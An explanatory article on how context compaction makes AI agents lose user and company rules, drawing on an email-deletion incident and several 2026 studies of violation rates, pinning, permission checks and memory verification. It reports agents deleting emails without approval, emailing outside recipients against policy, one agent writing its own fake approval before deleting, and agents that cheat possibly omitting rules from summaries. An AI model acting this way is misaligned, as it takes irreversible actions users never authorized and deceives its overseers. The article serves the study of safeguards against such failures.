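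This is Yue's own account, and the cause is not certain. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. Reports of the damage differ too. Fortune writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails.

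### From the instruction to the deletion

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with a mailbox of 460 emails. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool for deleting emails that needed no separate approval.

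At first the agent lists up to 25 emails at a time and deletes nothing. Each page adds to its context, and once the context exceeds 100,000 tokens, a language model replaces the original messages with a summary. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails but omitted the instruction to wait. The agent then received an automated message to continue, which did not approve any deletions. Working from this summary, the agent used its deletion tool on ten emails.

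The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Keep going", which gave 100 sessions. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). These rates are rough because there were only 20 different summaries.

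Compaction loses the instruction before any retrieval, but it affects the agent's next action in the same way as null recall. Even if the system has saved the original history to a file, the agent needs a reason to open it, and "Keep going" does not give it one.

### Violations before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect in seven models in June 2026. In one scenario, a company rule forbids the agent to email anyone outside the company. The agent works through other tasks, the system compacts the agent's history, and the user then asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's tool call does something the rule forbids, such as emailing an outside recipient.

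Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each model, for 189 episodes per condition. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The post-compaction rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.1 did well because of the summaries it wrote. It broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, compared with 7% when it used its own. Chen also gave it two versions of a summary that were identical except that one left out the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes with that version and in none with the other, which is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations.

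Compaction raised violations most for rules that a model could not have inferred. The increase was 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but only 6 points for general safety norms. Models refused to disclose a customer's social security number whether or not the summary included the rule. An instruction to wait before deleting emails is probably closer to the spending limit, because deleting old newsletters is normal for an assistant.

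The 30% figure also depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that included the rule from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised violations to 78% after four rounds.

### When the summary keeps the rule

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shortening an agent's history does any harm by itself. The agents worked in 16 simulated settings. In one, the agent prepares to undo a faulty software release but has to wait for the release owner's approval. In six settings, the researchers varied whether the agent's context included the rules and whether the forbidden action was possible.

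| Rules in the context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 0% |
| Kept | Yes | 9.3% |
| Omitted | No | 0% |
| Omitted | Yes | 55.0% |

The two zeros follow almost by definition, because a run counted as a violation only if the agent made an unauthorized change. Time pressure had a smaller effect than the missing rules, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% in the last row.

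The researchers then compared three kinds of context in four other settings, with 100 runs of each. Agents committed no violations when they had the full history or a compacted summary that kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, the violation rate was 87%.

Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately, so the 87% violation rate describes what agents do once a rule is gone, not how often compaction removes one. They also chose the four out of ten settings with the highest violation rates. Across all ten, the rate was 62% without the rules and zero with them.

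### Which instructions disappear

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) examines how often ordinary compaction drops rules. It reports tests of coding agents on tasks that run for hours. In one benchmark, the agent must rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

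On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist. The model writes each new summary from a context that starts with the previous one, so it cannot recover a rule once a summary has omitted it. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some models compact more often than others, so part of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may reflect which models reached a tenth compaction.

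In these tests, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not cause them to start. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include that rule in a summary.

They also used a language model to extract 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. The next summary dropped 19% of the instructions, and it dropped some kinds far more often than others.

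| Kind of instruction | Dropped by the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login code" may exist only in the conversation, where compaction can remove it. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer who watched only the scores could easily miss the lost rules.

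The summaries in these sessions kept 81% of instructions, compared with 17% in the main tests by Wang and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and stated each instruction once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. Their summaries were only a few hundred tokens long. When the histories were 10,000 tokens long, the summaries in one of their scenarios kept about 90% of instructions.

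### When the agent has the right value and uses another

An agent can also act wrongly when its memory contains the right information. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested this with tasks spread over several sessions. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, the amount changes in a later session, and the agent then has to issue the refund. The agent succeeds only if it makes the correct change in the simulated system.

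With embedding search, GPT-4.1 mini received the current value in 55 episodes and was recorded as acting on it in 30. The search returned old and new amounts together without showing which was newer, and the agent sometimes averaged them, asked about them or picked the old one. The model therefore failed to act on the current value in at most 45% of these episodes, because the automatic check missed some cases in which the agent had used the value in a different format.

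A store that overwrites old values avoids this conflict. On tasks with changed facts, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 75% to 100% of the time with such a store, depending on the subject, and 35% to 70% with embedding search. Combining the two was worse than overwriting alone, because the search brought the old values back. When the researchers added outdated records at a rate of 30%, the combined store's success rate fell the most, by 25 percentage points. This was the only drop that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

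An agent can fail a task without having handled its memory badly. With the full transcript in its context, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks in which facts had changed, while three less capable models completed all of them. Opus quoted the remembered amounts but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. It asked for a supervisor's confirmation, which a company may well want.

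### Withholding doubtful memories

Some systems try to prevent wrong actions by withholding unreliable memories from the model. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) applies this to coding agents. Two database faults can produce almost identical error logs, although one is fixed by closing a leftover connection and the other by updating the database's structure. A search that matches the logs can easily return the wrong repair, and agents tend to copy the past cases they retrieve, including the mistakes.

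Iscan's controller decides whether to insert a memory, withhold it or ask for feedback. It bases the decision on 16 features of the search results, including whether the commands and file paths match and how often similar memories have been wrong. The scoring rule subtracts 4 points for a wrong insertion and adds 2 for a verified success, so the controller should insert a memory only when success is considerably more likely than error.

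In a replay of 80 past events, ordinary search inserted a wrong memory 17.5% of the time, while the controller, which could withhold memories, never inserted a wrong one. When Iscan removed that option, the controller's rate rose to 17.5%. But no language model took part in the replay, and labels attached to the events determined whether a memory would have helped. In a separate test of 56 cases, the controller avoided false insertions by withholding every memory, but withholding was wrong in 42.9% of cases.

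Withholding doubtful memories is also the wrong default for prohibitions. If an agent has a doubtful memory that the user wants to approve deletions, following it leads at worst to an unnecessary question, while withholding it could lead the agent to delete the user's inbox without asking. A controller would need to treat memories of limits differently from memories of repairs.

### Pinning rules

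The most direct way to protect rules from compaction is to keep them out of the summary. In Chen's version, called *pinning*, the system stores each rule in a protected block and puts it back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens to the context. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

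To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the scenario, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. Its lowest rate was 88%, for rules about actions, the kind that would protect an inbox. The model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document. It also doesn't remove rules, so one that the user has withdrawn could stay on the list.

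Pinning cannot help with a rule that nobody has stated, and the model may still disobey a rule it can see. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Pinning may have worked perfectly in Chen's tasks because each ended in a single action, while an agent that works through hundreds of emails has many more chances to break the rule.

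### Permission checks outside the model

An ordinary program can hold every deletion until the user approves it, whatever the agent remembers. This check on the delete tool would have stopped the deletions in all 30 sessions of the inbox experiment. A stop button that works outside the conversation would help too, since Yue's messages to the agent had no effect.

The check covers only the actions that a developer thought to include. If it guards deletion but not archiving, the agent can still empty the inbox by archiving everything. Some rules, such as an instruction to contact a client only about urgent matters, are hard to reduce to a list of actions. A check can also rely on bad information. If it looks up Alice's status in a memory that records a rumour as fact, it will let her in. And if a check requires approval too often, users may start to approve requests without reading them.

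A permission check does not prevent harmful advice. An assistant is allowed to give recipes, so no check on its tools would stop it from suggesting a recipe with almond flour to a user with a nut allergy.

### Rereading the source before an irreversible step

An agent can also check a memory before acting on it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) distinguishes between facts about the world, which an agent should verify with an outside source, and the user's intentions, which only the user can clarify. Checking every memory would be slow, so the agent has to decide when checking is worthwhile.

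*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that the agent stored 60 days ago. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a fully reliable check costs 2, and declining to send the parcel costs 20. If the agent checks first and declines when the address is wrong, the expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.

| Parcel | Loss if the address is wrong | Send unchecked | Check first | Decline |
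|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed documents | 30 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Expensive watch | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 20 |

The agent should send the documents without checking the address, but confirm it before sending the watch. If it can't confirm the address, it should not send the watch. Both deliveries rely on the same memory, so a score for that memory's reliability couldn't show which one needs a check.

The researchers built a system that makes this kind of calculation and tested it on 640 simulated cases, each run three times. Harm occurred in 68.8% of runs when the agent made no checks, 28.0% when it made every available check, and 7.0% when it used the system. Much of the harm that remained after full checking probably occurred because, in some cases, the agent had no way to check certain facts or the checks could return wrong answers. But the system was cautious, and let the agent go ahead with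 only 44.2% of the actions it proposed.

When agents choose which memories to check, they often choose badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent inherits six short memories, one of which forbids repeating a discount that had lost customers. In some cases, a later record has withdrawn the ban. The agent can read the sources of two memories before deciding. In the main run, six models checked the source of the ban only 20.1% of the time, and they followed the ban in 77.3% of the cases where it had been withdrawn.

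When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show the models that source, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models accepted the correction once they saw it, but they rarely looked for it. In a related test, the models were given one extra sentence of instruction, which was to prefer checking memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. This worked about as well as choosing the right source for them, though the test was built around such a limit.

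Rereading has to start from a record, so it can correct an outdated ban but not restore a missing one. If an agent has lost the instruction to wait, nothing prompts it to check. The action could prompt the check instead. Before its first deletion, the agent could search the saved conversation for anything the user said about deleting. That works only if the system has kept the conversation, and the search could still miss an instruction like "don't act until I tell you to", which does not contain the word "delete".
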